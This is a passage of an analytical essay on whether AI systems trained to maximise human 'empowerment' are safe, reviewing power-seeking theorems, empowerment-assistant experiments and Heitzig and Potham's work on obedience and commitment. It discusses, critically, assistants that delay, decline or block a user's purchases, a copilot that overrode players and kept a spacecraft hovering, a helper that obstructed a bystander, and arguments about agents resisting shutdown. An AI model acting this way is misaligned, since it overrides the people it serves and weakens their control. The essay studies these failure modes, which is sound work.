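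Thorstad also imagines adding a region called Dreamland to the agent's world, with a large number of connected states that differ only trivially, such as different ways of counting sheep. An agent that enters can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If real agents would enter, people could keep them harmlessly occupied there. If they wouldn't, because the states are too alike to matter, the number of states an option leaves open is a poor guide to whether they would resist shutdown.

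Measures of human power have the same problem, as in the earlier example of the woman who could write any 100 digits in a notebook. Deciding which differences matter to her requires some knowledge of her values.

Thorstad argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue power just because power would help it reach its goals. More money would help him in many ways, but he wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. Cannell's argument doesn't depend on people pursuing power, since the AI does that for them. But the saver might still object to her assistant's methods, for example if it made her richer by evicting a tenant.

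Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives some support to the modest version of the argument. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds that highly intelligent agents may tend to favour choices that leave options open. But he argues that leaving options open is different from maximising the chance that they remain. The saver might decline the boat to keep her options open without wanting to spend every weekend guarding her account against fraud. Gallow also argues that few goals remain instrumentally convergent without substantive assumptions about what an agent wants.

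*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) points out that the theorems also assume a goal can be scored separately at each moment and the scores added up. Cannell's formula makes the same assumption. It fits someone who wants to own a boat, but not someone who wants to keep a promise, because whether she has kept it depends on what she said earlier. The paper still defends a more general form of instrumental convergence. It proposes several formal definitions of power and argues that power under each definition is a convergent goal to some degree.

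### Optimising the proxy too hard

*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure often stops tracking what people care about once they make it a target. If a school is judged only by its exam results, it may stop teaching anything that isn't on the exam. Similarly, power might be a good sign that someone's life is going well but still be a bad thing to maximise.

Cannell replies that power is an exception. He argues that over long enough periods, the best plans for almost all reasonable values merge into one "golden path", which empowerment measures. On this view, optimising harder for power brings a system closer to what people want. He describes the result as close to the median of all self-centred goals. He also cites experiments in which rough measures of empowerment produce useful behaviour even over periods far shorter than a human life.

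The comparison of power with a median is doubtful. Turner and colleagues explain their detour example by noting that POWER is a mean, while the probability that an action is best behaves like a median. A route can have a high mean because it is extremely valuable for a few goals, even if another route is better for most. The experiments are also weak evidence because they took place in simple worlds, and Goodhart's law is most worrying when a powerful system finds options its designers never considered.

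One commenter compared the proposal to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theory that people value things that are surprisingly compressible, meaning that patterns in them allow a shorter description. Music is compressible, but a system that maximised compressibility wouldn't produce music. Similarly, friends and status make people more powerful, but a system that maximised power might find a better source of it that nobody would enjoy. Cannell answered that the empowering path is also the best long-term path for any reasonable values, and that any differences come from short horizons or heavy discounting. The saver's tree is a counterexample, because the bakery and the savings account remain different outcomes however patient the saver is.

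Another commenter had no idea how someone should spend a trillion dollars to empower a pet turtle. The commenter worried that an AI might learn what empowerment means from everyday examples and then have no clear way to apply it in an unfamiliar future. Cannell replied that he wants designers to build the measure of empowerment into the AI's objective, so the AI wouldn't have to learn the concept from examples. This approach helps only if the measure is sound.

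Cannell expects designers to avoid approximations bad enough to break the argument, partly because these would handicap a selfish AI just as much. But an AI that overestimates its own power will discover the error when its plans fail, whereas one that overestimates the saver's power may carry on as before while she suffers the consequences.

### The long-term part of what people value

Cannell limited his claim to long-term values because a pure power maximiser would never approve of, for example, a $100 meal, which gives up a little future power for pleasure now. He also accepted that empowerment does not match some goals at all, such as a wish to die. He still thinks that combining empowerment with learned short-term values is an important gain, because he expects long-term values to be much harder to learn.

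The combination would let the saver have her meal, but the bakery is a long-term goal that she might plan for over 20 years. An assistant with a perfect model of her short-term tastes could still leave the money in the account. It lacks information about what the money is for, and dividing her values into short-term and long-term ones doesn't separate that information from the rest.

Cannell is wary of giving an AI that information. He argues that the values furthest from the pursuit of power are the most likely to change, so fixing them in advance could be disastrous. One commenter replied that these values determine what the future will contain. In the saver's tree, the bakery, the degree and the house extension all begin with keeping the money, and only her other values can determine which she should choose.

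## Experiments with assistants trained to empower people

An assistant that always maximised the saver's power would never help her open the bakery. A copilot trained for a simulated spacecraft failed in a similar way. When its reward gave too much weight to empowerment, it hovered and stopped people from landing. But assistants with related objectives have cleared paths, held doors open and finished lines of code for people without being given those people's goals.

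Most of these assistants were trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which an assistant tries different actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and gradually shifts towards those that bring more reward. In these experiments, the reward was wholly or partly an estimate of how much power or choice someone else had.

### Clearing a path

In 2020, Du and colleagues tested an assistant with a simple program in place of a person. The program walked straight towards a goal on a grid but couldn't move the heavy blocks around it. The assistant could move the blocks but couldn't see the goal. Its reward was the logarithm of the number of arrangements that the program and the blocks could end up in. For comparison, a second assistant tried to work out the goal from the program's movements. A trial counted as a failure if the program hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

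In one set of trials, the walker started in the middle of the grid with a block on every side. When the goal-guessing assistant had only two candidate goals and one of them was right, it succeeded every time. The walker then took 2.6 steps on average, compared with 4.8 with the empowerment assistant. When the true goal wasn't among the candidates, the goal-guessing assistant's success rate fell to 55%, and when it treated every square as a candidate, its success rate fell to 50%. The empowerment assistant succeeded in all 100 trials.

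The goal-guessing assistant usually failed by moving a block onto the true goal. The walker then stopped beside the block, so its movements gave no further clues about the goal, and both stayed stuck. An assistant trained to give the walker more room would have moved the block away. The test suits empowerment well, though, because a walker shut in by blocks needs more room whatever its goal is.

This assistant needed a simulator to try out the walker's possible moves. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers that only had to watch another agent, the "leader". They rewarded each helper for the variety of states the leader might be in a few steps later. They left out variety caused by the helper's own actions, since a helper could otherwise raise its score just by moving around.

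In one task, the leader wants an apple behind a door that stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. The helper learned to stand on the switch. In a game of tag, helpers learned to protect the leader from agents that chase it. Franzmeyer and colleagues report that, across their tasks, the helpers did about as well as agents trained with direct access to the leader's reward, and sometimes better.

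Variety, like a count of reachable states, can overstate the leader's power. A lost leader that wanders at random also ends up in many different places, so a helper could earn reward by leaving it lost.

Du and colleagues approximated empowerment by the spread of final states after random actions, which took less computation but stopped working on harder grids. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, by Myers and colleagues, repeated the block task with two, five, seven and ten blocks. With two blocks, its new method learned more slowly than Du and colleagues' method but ended up doing about as well. On the harder versions, it did much better than the older method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random.

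Their method is *contrastive*, meaning that it learns by telling real examples from false ones. A neural network receives a situation, the person's action and several later situations, only one of which really followed, and learns to score that one highest. The researchers also train a second scorer that doesn't receive the person's action. If knowing the action makes the real future much easier to pick out, the action must have had a large influence, so the assistant's reward is the difference between the two scores.

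Myers and colleagues also tested the method in Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. A model trained on examples of play to imitate a human player took the person's part. In a cramped kitchen, the pair scored 91 points with the new method, 69 with an assistant that moved at random, 39 with one that inferred the player's reward, and 5 with the older empowerment method. The last two look weak because they scored below random movement, which is therefore the more demanding comparison. Across three kitchens, the new method beat random movement by 21% to 40%.

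In one kitchen, the assistant waited for the player to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, ignoring a second pot that was already nearly full. Myers and colleagues see this as following the player's lead. The objective rewards this behavior because it gives the player's choice of pot more influence on what happens. A player who just wanted the soup might have preferred help with the fuller pot.

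### Hovering instead of landing

Du and colleagues also ran a study with real people using Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires three thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The craft is hard to control, and most beginners crash. A copilot could override the player's input when it rated another action as sufficiently better. It received the craft's position, speed and tilt and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags.

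The copilot's reward had two parts:

reward = ordinary game reward + c × spread of the craft's final positions after random actions

The ordinary reward included landing at the right place, so this copilot was never trained on empowerment alone. Du and colleagues tried values from 0.00001 to 10 for c, the weight on empowerment, with simulated players and got the best results with 0.001.

They then compared this copilot with one that had the same ordinary reward but no empowerment term. Twenty people played 50 games with each. They landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The empowerment copilot slowed the craft and kept it steady, which gave people more time to steer. A simulated player who chose a wrong action 30% of the time succeeded in 12% of games alone, 9% with the ordinary copilot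 and 31% with the empowerment copilot.

The study's evidence that people had more control is weaker. Players agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. They also rated it higher for control over the craft, 4.7 out of 7 compared with 3.6, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once Du and colleagues corrected for the number of questions they asked. Players' comments suggested that the extra stability came with reduced control over the side thrusters.

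Du and colleagues found that when c was too high, the copilot often overrode the player and kept the craft hovering. The reward formula may explain why. A craft in the air can drift to many positions, but one on the ground can barely move, so landing reduces the spread of positions that the copilot is rewarded for. When c is high enough, the copilot earns more by preventing the landing.

Stephen Zhao, a commenter under Cannell's post, saw this result as evidence of a flaw in the objective. He had considered a research project on human empowerment and decided against it partly because of this problem. He thought people sometimes want to commit to a decision even if it reduces their power, as when the player decides to land. Cannell replied that almost every machine-learning system fails with some settings, and that this one worked with the right setting. He added that the game is far too short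 for his own argument to apply, because hovering maximises power only over the next few moments. He expected landing safely to be the most empowering plan if the craft had limited fuel, a crash meant death, and the player could live for years after landing.

Zhao rejected the first reply because, as he understood it, the proposal treats human empowerment as a safe target for optimisation. He seems right that designers can't simply maximise empowerment if giving it more weight can make the outcome worse. Even the successful copilot had a separate reward for landing, so the experiment supports adding empowerment to another objective, which is much less than Cannell had claimed.

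Cannell's point about the length of the game is stronger. The copilot also used a crude substitute for empowerment, so the failure doesn't show what an accurate long-term measure would do. But in his revised game, landing leads to a longer life with more options, which removes the conflict Zhao described. If the game is too short to be evidence against his argument, the higher landing rate isn't evidence for it either. A fairer test would keep the limited fuel and compare landings that open up more options with landings that close them off.

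The helpers trained by Franzmeyer and colleagues provide some evidence that the horizon matters. In one layout, the leader's apple lies in a dead end, and the leader can reach it only if the helper gets out of the way. Helpers that looked far enough ahead moved aside. Those with a shorter horizon blocked the entrance, because a leader in a dead end has few places to go next. Over more steps, the leader can collect the apple and walk back out, so the dead end limits its choices less.

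This supports Cannell's view that some obstruction comes from short-sightedness. Looking further ahead helps here because the leader can leave. If the entrance closed permanently behind the leader, looking further ahead would make the loss of choice look larger.

### Where a coding assistant should stop

In a very different experiment, the assistant avoids hovering because it tries to do only what the person was about to do anyway. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) worked with coding assistants, which suggest the next piece of a program as someone types. They were concerned with a common annoyance. An assistant suggests a long block of code, and the programmer accepts it but then has to find and fix the part where the assistant wrongly guessed what she wanted.

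Their method, Empower, uses a language model to decide where a suggestion should end. The model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or piece of a word. Starting from a random point in a finished program, Empower multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that follow and stops before the product falls below a threshold. The researchers then train the assistant to write the selected passage and stop there.

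Suppose the next three tokens have probabilities of 0.98, 0.97 and 0.95, which multiply to about 0.90. If the fourth token has a probability of 0.5, the product falls to about 0.45. With a threshold of 0.8, the passage ends after the third token, and the programmer writes the fourth. Similarly, an assistant filling in a loan application for the saver might enter her name and address, then stop at the question about what the money is for.

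The link with empowerment is indirect. The mutual information between the programmer's next token and the later program can't exceed the entropy of that token. If an observer can predict what she will type, typing it gives her little influence, so she loses little when the assistant does it for her. But a choice can be hard to predict and still make no difference to what the program does, such as whether she calls a variable "total" or "result". The method would still stop at such a choice, because it estimates how predictable the choice is, not how much depends on it.

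Ellis and colleagues describe their objective as effective empowerment with a discount factor of zero, so only the programmer's next choice counts. This makes the method practical for language models, but it leaves out the long-term power that Cannell's argument is about.

In a test of Empower, 18 people each worked on one of two small programming problems. They worked on it for 25 minutes without help, then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. One assistant was a small language model trained with Empower. The other was the same model without the training, limited to 20 tokens per suggestion.

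Fourteen of the 18 participants (78%) said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more than the other assistant. If people had no real preference, a result at least this favourable to Empower would occur about 1.5% of the time (p = 0.015). Participants accepted 8.1% of Empower's suggestions and 6.2% of the other assistant's, a relative increase of 31%. Empower also made 38% fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long. After accepting a suggestion, participants deleted 26% less of it when it came from Empower.

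These figures suggest that the assistant was less of a nuisance, but they don't show that people could do more with it. Multiplying the acceptance rates by the number of suggestions gives about 17 accepted suggestions per person with Empower and 21 with the other assistant. The published results also don't include how many people solved the problem with each assistant, and everyone had already worked on it for up to 25 minutes. People may prefer fewer and shorter interruptions, which an assistant could offer without any theory of empowerment.

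Ellis and colleagues measured success at solving problems in a separate experiment, using a larger language model to simulate the programmer. This simulated programmer could accept or reject each suggestion and then add up to 10 tokens of its own. They report that Empower raised its success rate by an average of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, an assistant trained to write a fixed number of tokens. The table shows the share of problems solved with each kind of assistant.

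| Simulated programmer | Assistant model | Trained to write 20 tokens | No extra training | Empower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Llama-3.1-8B | 9.7% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-8B | 16.7% | 18.3% | 21.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3-14B | 14.5% | 16.1% | 24.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | 7.0% | 6.4% | 17.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 9.2% | 17.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Qwen3-14B | 8.8% | 8.6% | 17.0% |

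Empower has the highest success rate in every row, which is good evidence that the method helps in this setting. But only the first row has a gain close to 192%. The other gains over the 20-token baseline range from 31% to 151%, and the average of all six is about 107%. In four of the six rows, including the first, the baseline did worse than a model with no extra training, which accounts for part of the 192% gain. Compared with the model with no extra training, the gain in the first row is 66%. The abstract of the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, keeps the 78% and 31% figures but omits the 192%.

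The simulated programmer was also a larger model than any of the assistants, so an assistant that left the difficult parts to it would do well. The comparison can't show whether an assistant helped or just didn't interfere, because it doesn't include the simulated programmer working alone.

### What happens to a bystander

These experiments all measured how well one person or program did with the assistant's help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) added a bystander. The user and the bystander each walk towards their own goals on a grid of 25 squares, and whenever one of them reaches a goal, a new one appears. The assistant can move boxes that block the way. Its reward depends only on the user.

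One version of the assistant maximised the user's effective empowerment over three steps. To estimate it, Yang and colleagues fixed the user's first move, let everyone move at random for the next two steps, and measured how much the first move affected where the user ended up. Another version inferred the user's goal and helped with it. After training, the researchers checked whether the bystander had less power than with an assistant that acted at random.

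They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of ability. The table shows how often the bystander lost power.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box, and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

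The two objectives gave similar results when the assistant could move only nearby boxes. When the assistant had greater abilities, the empowerment assistant did much less harm than the goal-inferring assistant. The difference was largest when the assistant could freeze the bystander, which the goal-inferring assistant often did when the bystander moved near the user.

Yang and colleagues suggest a reason for the gap. When the empowerment assistant estimates the user's power, it assumes that the bystander moves at random, so it has already allowed for the bystander getting in the way. The other assistant may treat the bystander's movements as interference with the user's goal. If this explanation is right, a simplifying assumption protects the bystander, and an assistant with a more accurate model of the bystander might find freezing useful.

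Yang and colleagues' percentages count any loss of power, however small. An assistant that was equally likely to help or harm bystanders slightly would score about 50%, so several of these figures don't indicate a general tendency to harm. With an empowerment assistant that could move any box, the bystander did at least as well as under random assistance in 69% of layouts.

Whether the bystander loses also depends on what the trained assistant is compared with. In one layout, the bystander starts out trapped in a corner by a box that the trained assistant never moves. An assistant that moved boxes at random would sometimes free the bystander, so leaving the box in place counts as a loss compared with that assistant, but not compared with having no assistant.

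The evidence of harm is clearer in individual layouts. In one, the empowerment assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal until the end of the game. In another, it arranged the boxes into a narrow passage and stayed inside it until the user headed that way. The assistant's reward didn't include the bystander's power, so neither outcome required hostility towards the bystander.

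To protect bystanders, Yang and colleagues rewarded an assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 layouts in which agents had to collect a key before reaching their goals. An assistant that served only the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of them. The new reward increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those layouts and had no significant effect in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals. The new reward is also harder to apply with more bystanders, because the assistant has to know what actions are open to each of them.

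### What these tasks cannot test

The case for empowerment is strongest over long periods, but these experiments are very short. Yang and colleagues look three steps ahead, and Ellis and colleagues consider only the next choice. A game of Lunar Lander lasts at most 1,000 simulation steps. Franzmeyer and colleagues did find that a longer horizon changed a helper's behaviour, but they compared horizons of a few steps with ones only a few steps longer. The saver's plans for a bakery might span 20 years, during which prices, her health and her wishes could all change.

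Most choices in these tasks are also easy to undo. An assistant can move a block back, a programmer can delete a line, and a player who crashes can start another game. The theory often makes a similar assumption. Myers and colleagues prove that, with a sufficiently long horizon, effective empowerment puts a floor under the average reward a person achieves:

average reward ≥ (e/β) × √(effective empowerment)

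Here e is about 2.718, and β is the accuracy of her choices, as in the earlier model of menus. The proof assumes that her possible goals are spread evenly over all states and that she can eventually reach every state. The second assumption rules out choices that permanently close off some of her options, such as signing away a house. Even when both assumptions hold, the result guarantees only a minimum, so an assistant could raise that minimum while lowering the reward she actually gets.

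In Lunar Lander, a successful landing ends the game, so the player can't undo it. A heavily weighted empowerment term made the copilot obstruct the player in this game. One game is too little evidence for a general rule, but the result suggests that tasks with irreversible choices deserve more attention than further tasks with movable blocks.

None of the five studies tested a system more capable than its user across a wide range of tasks. The copilot was better than its user at keeping a spacecraft steady but had no information about where to land. The coding assistants were small language models, with 8 or 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and their users could reject any suggestion. None of the studies trained a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). Ellis and colleagues knew of no earlier work that had trained language-model agents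 to empower people.

Ellis and colleagues' method leaves a decision to the person when a language model can't predict what she will do, so a more capable model that predicted her better could leave her fewer decisions. They expect that future assistants could recognise which actions someone would predictably take and take them automatically. If the saver had looked at the same boat every day for a month, such an assistant might buy it before she had made up her mind.

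## Would the system stop people from using their power?

An assistant that maximises the saver's power has a reason to keep her from ever buying her boat, whereas one that predicts her well might buy it too early. Charlie Steiner raised this objection in a comment under *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*. He compared the way a person's values change to water running downhill. Some water settles in a nearby pond, but some reaches the ocean, where too many rivers end. Similarly, an AI that aims only to make people powerful would steer them all towards the same place, whatever they cared about at the start. Steiner wrote that it would even oppose his pursuing his own aims, "because I might spend my power on them".

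Steven Byrnes, who writes about neuroscience and AI safety, was sceptical of Cannell's proposal for much the same reason. He expected such an AI to want him to accumulate resources without spending them. He also expected it to want him to share that preference, which is a separate danger. In a later post, *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes says he likes having money because he has used it to get many other things he likes. If he could never use it, he would lose that reason for liking it.

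Zhao gave examples of people who want to commit themselves, such as tourists who take a submarine deep into the ocean and environmentalists who volunteer to be tied to a tree. The tourists accept less freedom for a few hours so they can see the deep sea. The environmentalists want the restriction itself, because a protester who could easily be talked into leaving would not delay the loggers for long.

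### Declining, delaying and blocking

Steiner's objection covers several kinds of behaviour, some much worse than others. Suppose the saver tells her assistant to pay the boat's seller. The assistant could decline, which would leave her free to go to the bank herself. It could delay by scheduling the payment for next month or asking again whether she is sure. Or it could block her by cancelling a payment she made without its help. The copilot that hovered instead of landing blocked the player in this way by overriding the player's controls.

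These differences matter a great deal to her, but a power-maximising assistant would compare them only by how much power each leaves her with. If declining makes her give up on the boat, the assistant has no need to go further. If she then goes to the bank, the assistant would have to cancel the payment to keep her options open. The measure has no rule against interfering with purchases she makes herself, so unless the designers add one, the assistant is limited only by what it is able to do.

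The boundaries between the three also depend on circumstances. A week's delay is harmless if the boat will still be for sale, but it blocks the purchase if the offer expires on Friday. Declining is a mild response from an assistant that handles one of her several accounts, but it is close to a block if the assistant handles all her money and she no longer knows how to make a payment without it.

### Exchanging one kind of power for another

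Cannell's most direct reply to Zhao was that in most examples where people seem to spend power, they are exchanging one kind of power for another. Money spent on an evening with friends becomes social power. The submarine trip gives the tourist knowledge and a good story to tell, which helps her socially. If this is right, an assistant that measured power broadly enough would approve of much of what people buy.

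Whether the assistant approved would depend on how much power she gained from new friends compared with how much she lost by spending the money. Suppose the saver has eight ways to use her money and two groups of friends she could spend a weekend with. If these choices are independent, she has 3 + 1 = 4 bits of power. The submarine trip would leave her with four ways to use her money, or 2 bits, so she would need four groups of friends afterward to break even. With three, she would have 3.58 bits in total, and the assistant would count the trip as a loss. The calculation would leave out her reason for going, even if she had wanted to see the deep sea since she was a child.

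The protester's case is more complicated, because tying herself to the tree does give her some power. It may raise the chance that the forest survives from, say, 10% to 60%. But it also prevents her from doing almost everything else while she stays there. If a system gives every possible goal equal weight, the many goals that become harder to achieve will probably outweigh the one that becomes easier. The system would then advise her to go home, even if saving the forest is the only one of those goals she cares about.

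Cannell's reply works better for gifts, if the system counts other people's power. Heitzig and Potham combine the power of several people in a way that gives most weight to whoever has least:

P = −log₂ (sum of 2^(−ξI) over all people)

Here I is each person's power, and ξ (xi) controls how strongly the formula favours people with less power. Suppose the saver has 3 bits, her niece has 1, and ξ = 1. P is then about 0.68. If she pays for a degree that lowers her power by one bit and raises her niece's by one, P rises to 1. If she instead buys herself a boat that lowers her power by one bit and leaves her niece's unchanged, P falls to about 0.42. An assistant with this objective would pay for the degree but resist buying the boat, regardless of which she wanted.

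Cannell accepted that some spending isn't an exchange, such as an expensive meal that someone eats alone at home. He expected this to matter less in a distant future where people exist as software and can have almost any pleasure for free. The exception is larger than he suggests for people who still have to pay for their pleasures. Money can buy social standing, and social standing can bring new opportunities, but at some point a person does something because she wants to do it. Byrnes similarly commented that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves. Cannell's reply explains why an assistant might let someone exchange money for standing or opportunities, but it doesn't explain why the assistant would let her use them for something she wants for its own sake.

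### Leaving the rest to learned values

Cannell would use learned short-term values to handle these exceptions. A model of the tourist's tastes could predict that she would enjoy the submarine trip, so a system that combined empowerment with such a model might allow the trip as well as the meal. Cannell also suggested matching the AI's discount rate to a human one, which would change how long the AI would keep refusing.

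It would do much worse with the protester. Being tied to a tree is cold and uncomfortable, so a model of her short-term wishes would predict that she would rather be indoors. The long-term part of the system would penalize the loss of options and perhaps a criminal record. Both parts would therefore rate the protest as a mistake, because neither accounts for her reason for it, which is a long-term goal other than power. Many important uses of power are like this, such as raising a child or spending ten years on a novel that may never sell. They are tiring in the short term and use up time and money that could have kept other options open.

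Even when the learned part approves, the system must weigh bits of power against satisfied wishes. If it gives power too much weight, the assistant will refuse the meal as well. Neither measure determines the right weight.

Zhao considered a different combination, in which the system would have one mode that increased a person's power and another that inferred her goal and helped her reach it. A higher-level part would switch to the second mode when it detected that she intended to commit to a choice. He doubted that this would work, since the second mode brings back the problems of inferring goals. But the design does switch to helping at the right moment. The saver's assistant needs to recognise that she has now decided to buy a boat and help her, without having to predict years in advance that she will want one.

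### Power over the system itself

Cannell also gave a more fundamental reply. A later comment in Steiner's thread argued that the AI would want to erase the impact of a person's goals, whether or not it changed the goals themselves. Cannell answered that an AI that truly seeks to empower someone also seeks to give her power over itself, so it can't be working to cancel the effect of her goals. An AI that ignored her orders would leave her with less power, because she couldn't influence what it did.

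One commenter objected that the proposal has failed if a person must overpower the AI or negotiate with it to get something she legitimately wants. Cannell thought she wouldn't need to negotiate, because the AI would already be trying to give her more options.

A small example shows when this is right. Suppose the saver can order her assistant to buy the boat (A) or the bakery (B), or she can wait and keep her savings. Either purchase uses up all the money and leaves her no further choices. Her power before she gives an order depends on how the assistant will respond to it.

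| How the assistant treats an order to spend | What she can bring about | Her power before ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Always carries it out | A, B or keeping her savings | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits |
| Carries it out half the time, at random | A or B with a 50% chance, or keeping her savings | 0.58 bits |
| Always blocks it | Keeping her savings | 0 bits |

The figures here are the same for channel capacity and for Heitzig and Potham's individual power (with ζ = 2). An assistant choosing in advance how to treat her orders would do best to obey them all. Cannell is therefore right that her power includes power over the assistant, and that a policy of blocking everything would defeat its own purpose.

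Suppose she orders the boat. If the assistant pays for it, she has 0 bits of power from then on. If the assistant holds the order back until tomorrow, she still has her savings and can choose again, so she has 1.58 bits, as long as the assistant will honour tomorrow's order. Delay therefore scores higher, and it scores higher again each day she repeats the order. But if the assistant always delays, she can't bring about A or B. Her power was then 0 bits from the start, and the assistant was wrong each time it scored delay at 1.58 bits.

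### A plan the assistant has no reason to keep

Economists call a plan *time-inconsistent* if it is the best plan to make in advance but not the best to carry out when the time comes. For example, a teacher announces an exam so that students will study. Once they have studied, the teacher could save everyone trouble by cancelling it, but if students expect that, they won't study. The assistant's plan to honour orders is time-inconsistent too, because it gives the saver power before she chooses, but carrying it out afterwards takes power away.

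It therefore matters whether the assistant includes its own future behaviour when it measures her power. If its designers calculated her power as though any order would go through, the assistant could block every purchase and still record 1.58 bits each day. Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids this error because one of their axioms requires it to reflect what the assistant will actually do. If the assistant will never pay for a boat, her capability for owning one through the assistant is zero. The measure in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* would also reveal the problem, because it depends on how much her actions change what happens next.

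Measuring her power honestly stops the assistant from crediting her with power she doesn't have, but it doesn't give the assistant a reason to pay today. As long as there is a fair chance that the assistant will honour a later order, delaying today's order leaves her with more power than carrying it out.

Chance might eventually get her the boat. Heitzig and Potham's system usually chooses the action with the highest score, but it sometimes chooses a worse one as a precaution against errors in its model. The higher the parameter β_r, the less often it does this. At β_r = 5, an action that scores one bit lower than another is 1/32 as likely to be chosen.

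Suppose the saver repeats her order every day and discounts the future by 1% a day, and the assistant considers only the power she will have immediately after its decision. By the paper's formulas, an assistant with β_r = 5 that correctly predicts its own behaviour would carry out about 2.7% of her orders. If it carried out more, waiting would leave her with more power and the assistant would have more reason to delay, while if it carried out fewer, it would have less reason to delay. She would have to give the order about 37 times on average, or about 88 times with β_r = 10. Most people would go to the bank themselves or give up on the boat long before that. The assistant eventually obeys only because it sometimes picks an action that it rates as worse.

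A binding commitment would solve this problem. If the assistant could make a promise that it couldn't later break, it would keep the advantage of the first row of the table. In Heitzig and Potham's framework, a commitment removes the actions it rules out from those available to the system, and the state of the world includes a record of past commitments. A practical version might be an instruction that tells the saver's bank to release the money when she asks and that the assistant can't cancel.

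### How often to ask for confirmation

Honouring every order immediately has a drawback, since people sometimes give the wrong order. Heitzig and Potham analyse a case in which a person wants either A or B. Before she says anything, the system chooses a number k and commits itself to act once she has given the same order k times in a row, so it asks for confirmation k − 1 times. If her answers don't agree, the process starts again. She says the wrong thing with probability ε (epsilon) each time, and each statement takes one time step. If γ is her discount factor, her capability for whichever goal she has is

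C = γᵏ(1 − ε)ᵏ / (1 − γᵏ[1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ − εᵏ])

The numerator is the discounted probability that she gives the correct order k times in a row. The expression in square brackets is the probability that her answers are mixed and she has to start again, and the denominator accounts for all her further attempts. The results below use a discount factor of 0.99 and an error rate of 10%.

| Times she must state the order | Chance that the system ends up doing what she wants | Average number of steps | Capability C |
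|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 1.0 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 2.4 | 0.964 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 4.1 | 0.958 |

Two statements are best, so the system asks once whether she is sure and then acts. A third statement would prevent nearly all the remaining mistakes, but the harm from the extra delay would slightly outweigh that benefit.

The best number of statements depends on how often she makes mistakes. With the same discount factor and an error rate of 1%, the system would act on her first order. At 30%, it would require three statements. At 48%, where her answers are close to random, it would go back to two, because she would often fail to confirm a correct order. The best number also depends on her patience. If she could answer only once a day but discounted the future by 5% a year, it would be four at a 10% error rate. That seems reasonable for a $50,000 boat, but people would soon switch off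 an assistant that required four statements to order a sandwich.

Heitzig and Potham contrast this with systems that maximise channel capacity, which doesn't account for human error and so gives no reason to ask for confirmation. They add that a system using a discounted version, like the one in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, would obey immediately. They don't prove this, but it is plausible, because an order adds to that measure only if it changes something, and sooner changes count for more. Such an assistant would be less likely to delay buying the boat, but if the saver made mistakes at the rate in the example, it would buy the wrong thing 10% of the time.

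### What the promise to obey depends on

Heitzig and Potham write that the system will "eventually obey", because otherwise the person couldn't attain her goal in the first place. This is a good reason for the system to adopt a policy of obedience before she has chosen. After she has chosen, their example relies entirely on the commitment. The rules of the example require the system to choose a finite number of statements, after which it can only act.

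Suppose the commitment weren't binding, and the saver had just ordered the boat and confirmed the order. Buying the boat would leave her with 0 bits. Sending her back to the start would leave her with 0.89 bits, as long as the system was expected to follow the rule next time. The system that chose to require two statements would therefore prefer to break that rule as soon as it applied.

The example also assumes that the system is perfectly impatient, meaning that it chooses k by considering only how much power she has at that moment. This simplifies the mathematics but removes one of the main reasons for delay. Heitzig and Potham point out that holding back an irreversible action leaves a person with the power to decide for longer. A patient system would count that extra time in favour of a larger k, even if she never made a mistake. The figure of two statements therefore applies to a system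 that gives no weight to preserving her options for later, unlike the kind of system Steiner was worried about.

A related proposal lets the person choose among commitments. The system labels a limited number of buttons, each with a policy that it promises to follow if she presses it. To choose the policies, it could divide her possible goals into groups, find the best policy for each group, and then move each goal to the group whose policy served it best. It would repeat the last two steps until the groups stopped changing. One button might have the system buy a boat within her budget, while another might have it look for bakery premises. She would have real control over what happened next, and the system wouldn't need to know her goal in advance. But here too, Heitzig and Potham assume that the system cares only about her immediate power, and that pressing a button binds it to the promised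 policy.

They also prove a more general result about commitments, for a person who plans perfectly but is unsure what the system will do. Suppose the system can bind itself to any fixed policy at the start. If it commits to the policy that would maximise her long-term power without a commitment, she has at least as much power as she would if it followed that policy without committing, and usually more. She gains because she knows what the system will do. If the saver knows that her assistant will pay any bill she approves by noon, she can arrange her day around that. A system that maximised channel capacity would have no reason to make such a promise, because that measure doesn't depend on what she believes.

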